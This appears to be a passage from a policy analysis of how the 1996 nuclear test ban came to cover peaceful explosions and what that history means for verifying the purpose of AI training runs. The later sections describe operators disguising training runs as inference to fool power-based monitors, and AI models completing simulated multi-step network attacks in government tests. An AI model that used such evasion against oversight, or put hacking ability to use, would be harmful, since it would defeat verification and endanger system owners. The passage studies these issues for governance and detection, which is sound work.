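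Forty-one states, including Australia, sponsored the paper. Among them were Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons, the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested them, and many developing countries, including Algeria, Cambodia, Kenya and Sri Lanka. This made it hard for China to present the issue as one between rich and poor countries. Johnson thinks the paper was also cleverly drafted, since most of it was a list of facts.

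China managed to have some sentences removed, and it added words asking the negotiators in Geneva to consider "future developments" as well as the present situation. Russia accepted the result but reserved the right to return to the subject. The responsible committee then adopted three paragraphs on Article V by consensus.

The paragraphs never gained full authority, because the conference could not agree on a final declaration. The main dispute was over nuclear disarmament, not peaceful explosions. Australia and Finland still quoted the paragraphs in Geneva. Sha Zukang, China's ambassador, responded by citing the declaration of the 1985 review conference, which had endorsed Article V. He was right that this was the last text on the subject that all members had formally adopted. By 1995, however, no country was still carrying out peaceful explosions, as the Soviet Union had been in 1985.

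Events after the conference made any exception harder to defend. On 15 May, days after the conference closed, China tested a nuclear weapon, and in June France announced a new series of tests. Johnson reports that many non-nuclear states felt betrayed, having just agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely, and that some hardened their positions in Geneva.

### China's case

Sha's main argument was about development. China had a huge population and little energy or mineral wealth per head, he said, so it "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". He added that arms control should not hinder science and technology for peaceful purposes, a principle that many developing countries shared. In January 1996, General Qian Shaojun told the negotiating committee that the American and Soviet disappointments were not "a good ground to ban PNE as a technology".

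China's case was stronger than its isolation suggests. The two superpowers had carried out about 150 peaceful tests before giving up, and they were now asking a poorer country to renounce the technology without trying it. The ban would have no end date, but their evidence was about the explosives and economics of the 1960s and 1970s. Some Soviet projects had also worked. The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* reports that Russia's atomic energy ministry gave Chinese scientists extensive data that was supposed to show that peaceful explosions could be safe and economic for a developing country.

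China had no programme of peaceful nuclear explosions itself, which weakened its case for allowing them. It was asking other governments to accept a present risk for a benefit that might never come.

Sha did not deny the risk of misuse. China proposed that only the nuclear-weapon states should carry out peaceful explosions, under a strict application and approval procedure, with international monitors on site for "the whole process". The proposal amounted to a licensing scheme that was, on paper, stricter than the PNET.

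The technical reply, as the Acronym Institute summarises it, was that a peaceful programme could produce data useful for weapons, and that verifying it brought no military benefit would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. Monitors could confirm that a state was really digging a reservoir, but they would have to study the device's design to judge what its makers had learned from it, and governments had refused to allow that since the talks of 1958.

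### India's amendment and Pakistan's objection

China's plan to limit the right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions to the nuclear-weapon states caused a further difficulty, because India proposed to extend that right to "States Parties which had conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion". Outside the five recognised powers, only India claimed to have done so. It had defended its 1974 test by calling it peaceful, and under its proposal that description would have given it a legal privilege.

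Johnson believes that India wanted the kind of recognition that the NPT denied it, and also wanted to make trouble for China, its regional rival. This explanation is plausible, since India could hardly have expected the amendment to succeed and said elsewhere in the talks that it opposed peaceful explosions.

Pakistan had close relations with China but had opposed the exception since June 1994, when its ambassador said that "the so-called peaceful nuclear explosions contribute towards nuclear proliferation". Johnson thinks Pakistan cared more about denying India a military advantage than about helping China.

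### Why support for Iran's text collapsed

Early in 1996 two proposals seemed to offer China a compromise. One was an idea from the 1977–1980 talks that Russia informally revived, a moratorium on peaceful explosions until they could be carried out without military benefit. Russia never formally proposed it, and the Russian delegation would not fight for peaceful explosions, speak out against them or block a consensus to ban them.

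Iran went further in a complete draft treaty that it presented in February. Under the draft, a state could ask the conference of all the treaty's members to approve a peaceful explosion "in exceptional circumstances", if it demonstrated a real benefit for research or civil use. Four-fifths of the members would have to agree, and inspectors would have to verify that the purpose was purely peaceful.

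Several governments that had opposed peaceful explosions liked this clause because it gave China a provision for them, but they thought no request would ever succeed. If 180 states joined the treaty, for example, 37 could block a request, and 41 states had just signed Australia's paper.

Opponents replied that the clause could do harm even if no one ever used it to carry out an explosion. A state that wanted approval would first have to show a real benefit, which would require studying nuclear explosives and their effects, so the clause implied a right to do that research. A strict test made this worse, because if approval depended on proving that an explosion had no military value, weapons laboratories could set up teams to design a device that passed, and governments could fund them for as long as the search lasted.

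It was also unclear who would have the right. If every member had it, it would conflict with the NPT, which forbids non-nuclear members to make nuclear explosives. If only the five nuclear powers and states outside the NPT had it, the new treaty would protect their research indefinitely. Johnson asked Iranian diplomats which they meant, and they answered that the treaty should be non-discriminatory and consistent with the NPT.

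She and other campaigners took these objections to the delegations. In an article at the time, she warned that the concession might prove "a life-saver for the nuclear weapon laboratories". Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico led the opposition, and by the end of March most delegations had turned against the clause.

The objection was probably exaggerated for the five nuclear powers, because they would have kept their laboratories anyway. When President Clinton accepted a complete ban in August 1995, he did so on condition that the United States keep modern, well-funded weapons laboratories and the ability to resume testing. The objection is stronger for India, or for a non-nuclear state that wanted a respectable reason to study explosives, because such a state would have gained a legal excuse it lacked.

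### The Canadian-Chinese compromise

Mexico was at first interested in Iran's approach. On 21 March its deputy foreign minister, Sergio González Gálvez, suggested another way to reassure China. The treaty would ban every nuclear explosion, and its members could amend it if peaceful ones ever became worthwhile. The final compromise followed much the same plan, but negotiators took three more months to reach it.

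China first offered the other nuclear powers a deal. It would accept Australia's wording for Article I in return for a new Article II, which would allow peaceful explosions "notwithstanding" the ban if the members agreed by consensus. Johnson reports that the other four were willing to concede something of this kind because they wanted Chinese concessions on verification. When news of the proposal got out, campaigners and non-nuclear states mobilised against it. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, left peaceful explosions out of the draft treaty he presented on 28 May.

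On 6 June, Sha announced that China could accept "a temporary ban on PNEs". Under the terms proposed on 18 June, every review conference would consider whether to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. If a conference agreed by consensus to allow them, the members would immediately begin work on arrangements for approving and conducting them.

Canada's ambassador often said his country had an "allergy" to peaceful explosions, but Canada offered to work on the text with China. The two countries moved the provision from Article II, next to the basic ban, to Article VIII, which deals with reviews of the treaty. A review conference would take up the subject only if a member asked. Most importantly, even if the conference agreed to allow peaceful explosions, this would lead only to a proposed amendment, so the ban would remain in force until the members changed the treaty. Ramaker put the compromise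 into his draft of 28 June, and it survived unchanged.

Article I of the treaty therefore keeps Australia's wording, with no exception. To carry out a peaceful explosion legally, a member would need to complete these steps:

1. It asks a review conference to consider permitting underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. The first such conference is due ten years after the treaty enters into force, which has not happened.
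2. The conference decides by consensus that states may carry them out.
3. The conference works out an amendment to recommend, which must "preclude any military benefits of such nuclear explosions".
4. An amendment conference adopts the change under Article VII.
5. Every state that voted for the amendment ratifies it.

Article VII requires a majority of all the members to vote for an amendment and none to vote against it. Johnson describes this as requiring consensus. The rule is slightly different, since a state can abstain or stay away without blocking an amendment, but the difference hardly matters for a controversial proposal.

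She also calls Article VIII more demanding than the ordinary procedure, because it requires unanimity twice. That is true for a state that uses it, but nothing in Article VII seems to prevent a member from proposing the same amendment directly. China did gain a small advantage, because a single member can use Article VIII to make a review conference consider peaceful explosions, whereas under Article VII a majority must support holding an amendment conference before a proposal is discussed.

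The hardest condition to meet is probably the one about military benefits. Even a canal project with no military aim could fail it, as it could have failed the earlier version of the condition in the talks of the late 1970s.

The compromise let both sides say they had got what they needed. A senior Chinese negotiator later told Johnson that it had been important for the treaty to mention peaceful explosions as something states could raise in the future. The other delegations had a ban that any one of them could keep in place. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs now describes the treaty's purpose as a comprehensive ban on weapon tests and "all other nuclear explosions".

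### The promise of Article V after 1996

Article V of the NPT still promised members the benefits of peaceful explosions, but the new treaty, the CTBT, banned such explosions. The NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000) addressed the conflict by affirming that Article V is to be interpreted in the light of the CTBT. In practice, members can have those benefits only if states first amend the CTBT.

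A review conference cannot repeal an article, so Article V remains in the NPT. But under the usual rules of treaty law, an agreement among the parties about what a clause means carries considerable weight. China joined the consensus, five years after resisting the milder Australian paragraphs.

The difficulty with this reading was that the CTBT had not entered into force. The same conference called for a moratorium in the meantime. According to the CTBTO, the body preparing to run the treaty, the call covered "any other nuclear explosions" as well as weapon tests. Such a moratorium is a political commitment and does not bind a state as a treaty in force would.

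### What decided the outcome

Hardly anyone in Geneva disputed that a civil nuclear explosive could also serve as a weapon. Sha implicitly accepted this by offering strict monitoring. Agreement on this point did not settle the argument, because China thought the answer was to license peaceful explosions, while most other governments wanted to ban them.

A narrower argument persuaded the doubtful governments in March 1996. They came to believe that even a strict licensing scheme would keep weapons research alive and give it a peaceful justification. Better inspection of the explosions would not have answered this argument, because it concerned the knowledge gained from them. The treaty's preamble gives a similar reason for the ban, saying that ending weapon tests and all other nuclear explosions limits the development of nuclear weapons. It makes no separate case against civil explosions.

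States gave up little by banning peaceful nuclear explosions, because the explosions had little economic value. Apart from China, their only known advocate was Russia's atomic energy ministry, and the Russian government would not fight for them. But their lack of value was not in itself a reason to ban them. The lack of demand even helped Iran's clause for a few weeks, since some delegations were happy to permit explosions they thought nobody would ever carry out.

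Environmental harm seems to have mattered less. Australia's paper mentioned it, but the LTBT already outlawed the dirtiest projects. The 1996 treaty's preamble notes only "the views expressed" that the treaty could help to protect the environment, and Cuba fought hard to include even that. France long opposed any reference linking nuclear testing to environmental damage, reportedly because it feared lawsuits.

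Bargaining explains the form of the ban on peaceful explosions, and it could easily have changed the substance. The other nuclear powers mostly disliked such explosions, but they were ready to accept a clause that left more room for them in exchange for Chinese help on inspections. Johnson credits campaigners and a group of middle powers with preventing this trade. The timing supports her account, since governments changed their minds soon after the objections circulated, but she took part in the campaign she describes.

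China's own choice was at least as important, because China could have vetoed the treaty. Many diplomats had assumed that its demand to allow peaceful explosions was a bargaining chip. Some feared that it wanted to delay the talks until after the American elections of November 1996, hoping that a Republican president would abandon the treaty and take the blame. Johnson suggests that the demand began as a respectable excuse for staying out. She thinks that by the time China's leaders decided to join, their negotiators had argued so well that the Chinese army believed them, and the negotiators needed a concession to show for their efforts. She infers this from China's behaviour. The cooperation with Russian scientists suggests that at least some Chinese officials were interested in the technology for its own sake.

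Most governments supported a complete ban because of the argument about weapons research, but that argument prevailed partly because so few of them would lose anything by a ban. If several countries had been running profitable gas fields with nuclear explosives in 1996, the argument would have been just as sound, but China would have had allies, and any of them could have blocked the treaty under the consensus rule.

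## What counts as a nuclear explosion, and how the ban stands now

Verifiers of a ban on all nuclear explosions need to know what counts as an explosion, even though they don't have to determine its purpose. A rule on large AI training runs would likewise have to define a run. The CTBT's text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids nuclear explosions in Article I without defining "explosion". The lack of a definition hardly matters for digging a canal, since a 100-kt blast is clearly an explosion, but it matters a great deal for the small experiments that weapons laboratories perform on plutonium and uranium.

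### The zero-yield standard

The accepted definition of a nuclear explosion comes from outside the treaty. According to US State Department fact sheets quoted in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026), the negotiators agreed to ban any "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind whether for weapons or peaceful purposes".

When a heavy nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction is subcritical and dies out; if *k* equals 1, it is critical and continues at a steady rate; if *k* is above 1, it is supercritical and grows. A test of a nuclear device breaks the ban once *k* exceeds 1, however little energy it releases. Read literally, this criterion for an explosion is too broad, because a power reactor is also slightly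 supercritical while its operators raise its output. The criterion relies on the unstated assumption that nobody would call this an explosion.

Diplomats call this the zero-yield standard, but in private talks in 1994 the five nuclear-weapon states discussed how large a nuclear yield to leave outside the ban. According to Johnson, the United States wanted to allow 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent, a figure it took from its safety rule for warheads. Britain wanted about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China would probably have wanted around 500 tonnes if there had to be a limit. American officials had debated a 1-kiloton limit in 1993, and in June 1995 the Pentagon was pressing for 500 tonnes as a compromise.

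These limits would have allowed much more than safety checks. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculated that yields of 100 to 200 tonnes were enough to study fusion in new warhead designs. In August 1995 the JASON group, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, found that tests below a kiloton would add little to the safety of existing warheads. Opponents of the ban had also argued that small tests should be legal because they were too hard to detect. From early 1995 campaigners for the ban replied that legal small tests would make illegal larger ones harder to spot.

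A threshold above zero is also a poor physical boundary. Suppose that every fission in an idealised device causes two more. Once the device has released the energy of 1.8 kilograms of TNT, it needs only 19 more doublings, each lasting about a hundred-millionth of a second, to reach almost a kiloton:

1.8 kg × 2¹⁹ ≈ 940,000 kg, or 0.94 kt

At *k* = 1, by contrast, the behaviour of the material really changes.

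France announced in June 1995 that it would conduct new tests, setting off protests and boycotts around the world. It accepted a zero-yield limit on 10 August, and President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day. Britain followed in September, China in March 1996 and Russia that May. Johnson gives most of the credit to public pressure and to the experts who supplied the arguments. The five powers' failure to agree on any other limit probably mattered as much, since their laboratories had different needs and each limit would have suited some better than others.

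They still kept the definition out of the text. At first, all of them except China preferred vague wording because it might leave room for small tests. China wanted precision, but it dropped its phrase about releasing nuclear energy once a common understanding seemed to exist. The standard therefore rests on public statements and the negotiating record. Daryl Kimball maintains in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five powers share it. Rusten urges the United States, Russia and China to confirm that they share it and to discuss how each applies it, which suggests that the understanding is less secure than a written definition.

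### Experiments near the line

In a hydronuclear experiment, chemical explosives compress nuclear material just enough to start a supercritical reaction with a very small yield. The zero-yield standard forbids this even when engineers only want to find out whether a warhead would be safe in an accident. The standard therefore makes no distinction among military purposes, or between military and civil ones.

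A subcritical experiment also uses chemical explosives and plutonium but keeps *k* below 1, so the treaty permits it. Some nuclei still split, so "zero yield" allows the release of a little nuclear energy. The US Department of Energy announced a series of such experiments in November 1995, during the negotiations, and drew criticism from Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

Laser fusion shows even more clearly that the amount of energy released doesn't determine what counts as a nuclear explosion. Lasers squeeze a tiny pellet of hydrogen until some of its nuclei fuse, with no fission chain reaction. In December 2022 a shot at the National Ignition Facility in California released about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, roughly the energy of three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. The shot released far more nuclear energy than a subcritical experiment does, yet the definition doesn't cover it. The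 research can serve both weapons science and civil energy.

Computer simulation involves no nuclear material. Laboratories use it to predict how ageing warheads will behave, and they check the programs against subcritical experiments and records of past explosions.

### The complaint from India and Indonesia

In June 1995 Indonesia proposed that the treaty should also ban laboratory tests and simulations of nuclear weapons. India proposed to forbid "any release of nuclear energy" caused by assembling or compressing nuclear material. Both governments argued that a ban on explosions alone would let the countries with the best laboratories keep improving their weapons.

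They had a good case, because the United States could build its simulations on the results of more than a thousand nuclear explosions, while India had carried out only one. France used its last six tests, in 1995 and 1996, partly to prepare for simulation. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference in June 1996 that the "technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" had shaped the treaty more than disarmament had. Mexico's Miguel Marín Bosch had made the broader complaint that advanced countries ban a weapon or activity for everyone once they no longer need it themselves.

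John Holum, who directed the US arms control agency, replied that the treaty would still stop the nuclear powers from pursuing new or advanced weapons technologies. He was partly right, because simulations are most reliable for designs close to those a country has already tested, and the laboratories would have had little reason to fight for a 500-tonne limit if computers could replace explosions completely. But his reply didn't address India's complaint that the treaty would restrain other countries more than the nuclear powers.

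There were also practical objections. Diplomats pointed out that India's wording would outlaw laser fusion, which India itself wanted to develop. A ban on simulation would have been nearly impossible to verify without letting foreigners read weapons programs, and an inspector who found a supercomputer would have had to ask what it was for. When Germany and Sweden tried to ban preparations for a test, opponents similarly objected that these were too hard to tell from legitimate work. Banning only the explosion kept the question of purpose out of the treaty but left a great deal of weapons research legal.

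Indonesia withdrew its proposal in February 1996. India offered to revise its own, but Johnson reports that no Western delegation took up the offer. She suspects that by 1996 India was looking for reasons to refuse the treaty, and in late 1995 American intelligence had detected apparent preparations for an Indian test. Even if she is right about the motive, the complaint about unequal laboratories was sound.

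### What monitors can detect

The CTBTO has 307 certified monitoring facilities out of a planned 337. They record shocks in the ground and sound waves in the oceans and the air, and they sample the air for radioactive material. The network can identify an explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and it detected all six North Korean tests. An explosion large enough to dig a canal or close a burning gas well would be much larger than that.

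The difficulty is with very small tests. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, told reporters in April 2026 that his organisation is "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to the news outlet Rudaw. The legal limit is zero, and 500 tonnes is about 280,000 times the yield that the United States once wanted to exempt.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the explosive in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. China called the allegations "outright lies".

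The same day, Floyd (2026) reported in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said the data alone could not establish their cause.

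The two statements are compatible, and the second leaves the charge open, though the first was easy to misread as clearing China. The Arms Control Association also describes data from other civilian seismic networks as inconclusive. Rusten puts the events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of China's former test site, which counts somewhat against the allegation. The US government also had a motive to accuse China, since President Trump had already spoken of matching other countries' tests, but that doesn't make the charge false.

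On-site inspectors might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and then only if 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve. Rusten suggests that, until then, the nuclear powers agree to place neutron detectors at their test sites, which could show whether an experiment had started a self-sustaining chain reaction. It is therefore possible to measure whether an experiment counts as a nuclear explosion, but only from close by.

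The dispute over China is about whether a nuclear explosion took place, which China denies. The 1974 dispute over India was about purpose, since India had announced its explosion and argued that it was peaceful. A ban that ignores purpose removes the need to tell peaceful explosions from weapons tests, but someone still has to establish that a nuclear explosion took place. A distant seismometer may not be able to distinguish a very small one from a chemical explosion or an earthquake.

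On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to study this problem. NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency, announced that the experiment had improved its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated the technique China had allegedly used. Russia had questioned similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024, so even research on detection can look suspicious to other countries.

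### The treaty in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga. It still could not enter into force, because 44 named states must all ratify first and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
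- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted parity with the United States.

Russia remains a signatory, so, like the United States and China, it still has a legal duty not to act against the treaty's object and purpose. All three also have voluntary moratoria on testing.

Those moratoria have come under strain. On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It was unclear whether he meant explosions, since Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo without setting off a nuclear device. Within days the US energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin nevertheless ordered his officials to prepare options for resuming tests, and his spokesman said Russia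 would test if the United States did so first. That autumn the United States was also the only country to vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty, which it had never voted against before.

The NPT's members began their 2026 review conference in April. Floyd warned that one country's test would start a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped", and he wanted the United States, China and Russia to ratify the test ban treaty together (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026). In October the Arms Control Association reported that no state was openly violating the treaty. But in an interview reported on 15 November, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026).

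All of these threats and accusations concern weapons. No state is known to have revived peaceful nuclear explosions. Since the treaty opened for signature, there have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which presented them as weapons tests. The absence of peaceful explosions is weak evidence that the treaty restrains anyone, because the civil programmes had already ended by then.

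The ban on civil explosions does not depend entirely on the CTBT, because the NPT already forbids its non-nuclear members to own nuclear explosive devices. India and Pakistan have joined neither treaty, so either country could set off a contained underground explosion for a civil project without breaking them, but neither has shown signs of wanting to.

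## Whether the purpose of a training run can be determined

Suppose a company declares a training run for a model with 500 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens of text and computer code. At six operations per parameter for each token, pre-training takes:

6 × (500 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The training run uses three times as much compute as the EU's threshold, and probably about a hundredth of what the largest runs of late 2026 use. The company says it wants a general assistant for office workers and programmers. A rival government suspects the model is for military planning and cyberattacks, and wants an inspector to find out. How much the inspector can learn depends on the access the company allows.

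### Power and chips

If the company uses 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and each performs about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, pre-training takes about 104 days. The chips would need at least several megawatts of electricity, so a rival might well notice the site. But data centres also run finished models for customers (inference) and do other heavy computing, so the inspector first has to establish that the chips are training a model.

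In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether a chip's electric current reveals what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a magnetic probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. In each, the chip was training or running one of 17 openly available language models, or doing one of 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training is identifiable mainly because updating the model's parameters causes a distinctive dip in power.

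They also made 680 recordings in which the operator disguised training as inference. Their improved classifier caught at least 99 percent of three kinds of disguise that it had not seen. It caught only 48 to 88 percent of a fourth kind until they added a rule, which raised the figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. These results are good, but they come from one chip and from models with at most 21 billion parameters.

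*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses sensors already built into the chips. The operator's own software reports the readings, so an inspector can trust them only if the hardware protects them from tampering. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it and probably guard it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses such a probe to test first whether the work an operator has declared is AI, and then whether it is training or inference.

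A positive result is strong evidence of a training run only if the company has no reason to fake one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on five computing loads that had a rhythm similar to training but did not train a model. Every rule classified all five as training in at least 97 percent of the recordings. An inspector with a positive result would therefore know only that the chips were following a schedule typical of training.

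None of these methods is designed to detect a run's purpose. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect chip activity to be much the same whatever the data, for example when a model answers questions about sports and when it answers questions about cybersecurity. Power and chip measurements can help confirm that the hypothetical run is a training run, but they give the inspector no reason to prefer the company's account of its purpose to the rival's.

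### Total computation

The inspector can estimate the total FLOP from the number of chips, how long they ran and how heavily they were used, but many different runs have the same total. Training a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, for example, would also take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Processing 10 billion of the company's tokens would take 3 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the run, whether they were military intelligence reports or recipes.

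The total does give some indication of how general the model is likely to be, because models built for a single kind of task are usually much smaller. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids and predict missing ones. Their largest has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 315 billion tokens, which comes to 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about one five-thousandth of the hypothetical run.

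An inspector could reasonably guess from the size of a training run alone that the company is training a general model. The inspector would still know little about the run's purpose, because general models have the widest range of uses. A high compute threshold therefore mostly covers the runs whose purpose is hardest to establish, and exempts narrow models whose field would have been fairly obvious.

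### Code

The training code specifies how data is split into tokens and what task the model learns. An inspector who read the code for a protein model would soon see that its tokens were amino acids. Code for a language model reveals much less, because the same code can train a model to predict the next word of a novel or of an army field manual.

Code is more useful for checking other claims. With it, the inspector can calculate the amount of computation directly from the numbers of parameters and tokens. Scher and Thiergart also point out that classifiers of chip activity need updating, with access to code, whenever someone introduces a type of work with a new signature.

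Developers may be able to prove some facts about their code without handing it over. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sorting computing work into broad classes from verifying particular properties of it. Verifying properties could use confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip processes data that outsiders cannot read. But governments would first have to agree on a property that indicates purpose. Proof that the company ran exactly the program it declared would not reduce the rival's suspicion about the program's purpose.

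### Training data

Training data is the best evidence of a pre-training run's purpose, and it makes some runs easy to tell apart. A run on protein sequences, for example, is clearly not meant to produce an office assistant. Intentions within a field are harder to identify. Maiwald and colleagues warn that specialised biological models, which are speeding up biotechnology, could also help someone design dangerous pathogens.

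The company's 10 trillion training tokens would be mostly web pages, books and code. If an inspector found classified documents or weapons manuals among them, that would be strong evidence of a military purpose. Finding none would prove little, since a military planner also wants a model that knows geography, logistics and programming.

The inspector could also look at what the company had left out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the data could keep a model from learning things that might help someone make biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from unfiltered text. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which eliminated 8.42 percent of the pre-training documents. A milder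 version used a second program, during the last stage of training, to keep documents that were probably harmless. Filtering took less than one percent of the training computation.

To avoid testing real weapons knowledge, the team asked about less dangerous related biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, but they performed as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pre-training could.

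Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. Token filtering made their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering was equivalent to only a thirtyfold reduction in computation. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger runs, but even O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained with about 1,300 times less computation than the hypothetical run.

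These experiments are good evidence that an inspector can learn something about what a model can be used for by examining its training run. An inspector who confirmed that the company had removed most of the advanced virology from the training data could be fairly confident that the company was not building a virology model, at least at that stage.

The confidence would not last long if the company kept training. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from their data, performance fell on viruses but hardly changed on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also answer questions about the missing subject when given the relevant text with the question.

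Even someone with access to every document would struggle to separate the hazardous text cleanly from the rest. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier caught 98 percent of the hazardous text, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Much of what an army wants from a model is probably not knowledge of this kind. The inspector could use the data to identify a narrow model's field or to check that a particular subject was missing, but not to tell a general civil model from a general military one.

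### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters, taken during or after training. An inspector who has one can run the model and test it. The tests may not reveal the purpose of the training run, however, because the model may have abilities that nobody was trying to give it. Rathi and Radford write that large-scale pre-training gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that post-training makes them usable.

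Hacking is the clearest recent case. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that could find and exploit flaws in software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic's own account, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), calls the ability a "step-change" over earlier models. The ability was one of the company's main reasons for restricting access.

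Independent tests of the model by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, included a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that no earlier model had completed. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In later tests Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and it also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system. The testers had told the models to attack, and the company network had no active defences, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded target.

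It is less certain that the ability was accidental. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* makes the same claim conditionally, which is closer to what the tests can support. The tests measured what the models could do, and only the developers know what they trained the models on. Anthropic also had some reason to present the ability as unintended.

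The pace of progress gives the by-product explanation some indirect support. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Help Net Security cites a figure of 4.2 months for software engineering from the testing organisation METR. Abilities that improve at such similar rates may well have a common source, though developers could also have trained for both.

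If Anthropic's account is even roughly right, testers could find that the hypothetical model hacks well even though the company only wanted a good programmer. Data filtering prevented the equivalent problem in biology, but it would probably not work here, because the company could hardly remove programming from a model meant for programmers.

Researchers can partly interpret a model's internal workings, but not well enough to give an inspector evidence of the training run's purpose that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles faced a comparable problem, because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside. They told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has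 no equivalent measurement.

An inspector can learn a good deal from a checkpoint about what the model can do, but much less about why the company trained it. Poor test results don't prove that the model lacks an ability, since another tester might have found a better way to bring it out.

### Post-training records

A developer's choices about a model's use are easiest to see in the records of post-training, which would include examples of good answers, the problems the model attempted and the rules for rewarding it. If a company said its model was for office workers, rewards for choosing bombing targets would make that hard to believe, while rewards for tidy spreadsheets would support it.

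Some records would still fit both accounts. A security team looks for flaws in software to repair them, and an attacker looks for the same flaws. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could find and fix weaknesses before such models spread. A company that trained a model specifically for this defensive work might have records much like an attacker's. If Mythos Preview's skills did come from general training, an inspector would find no security training in its records, despite what it could do.

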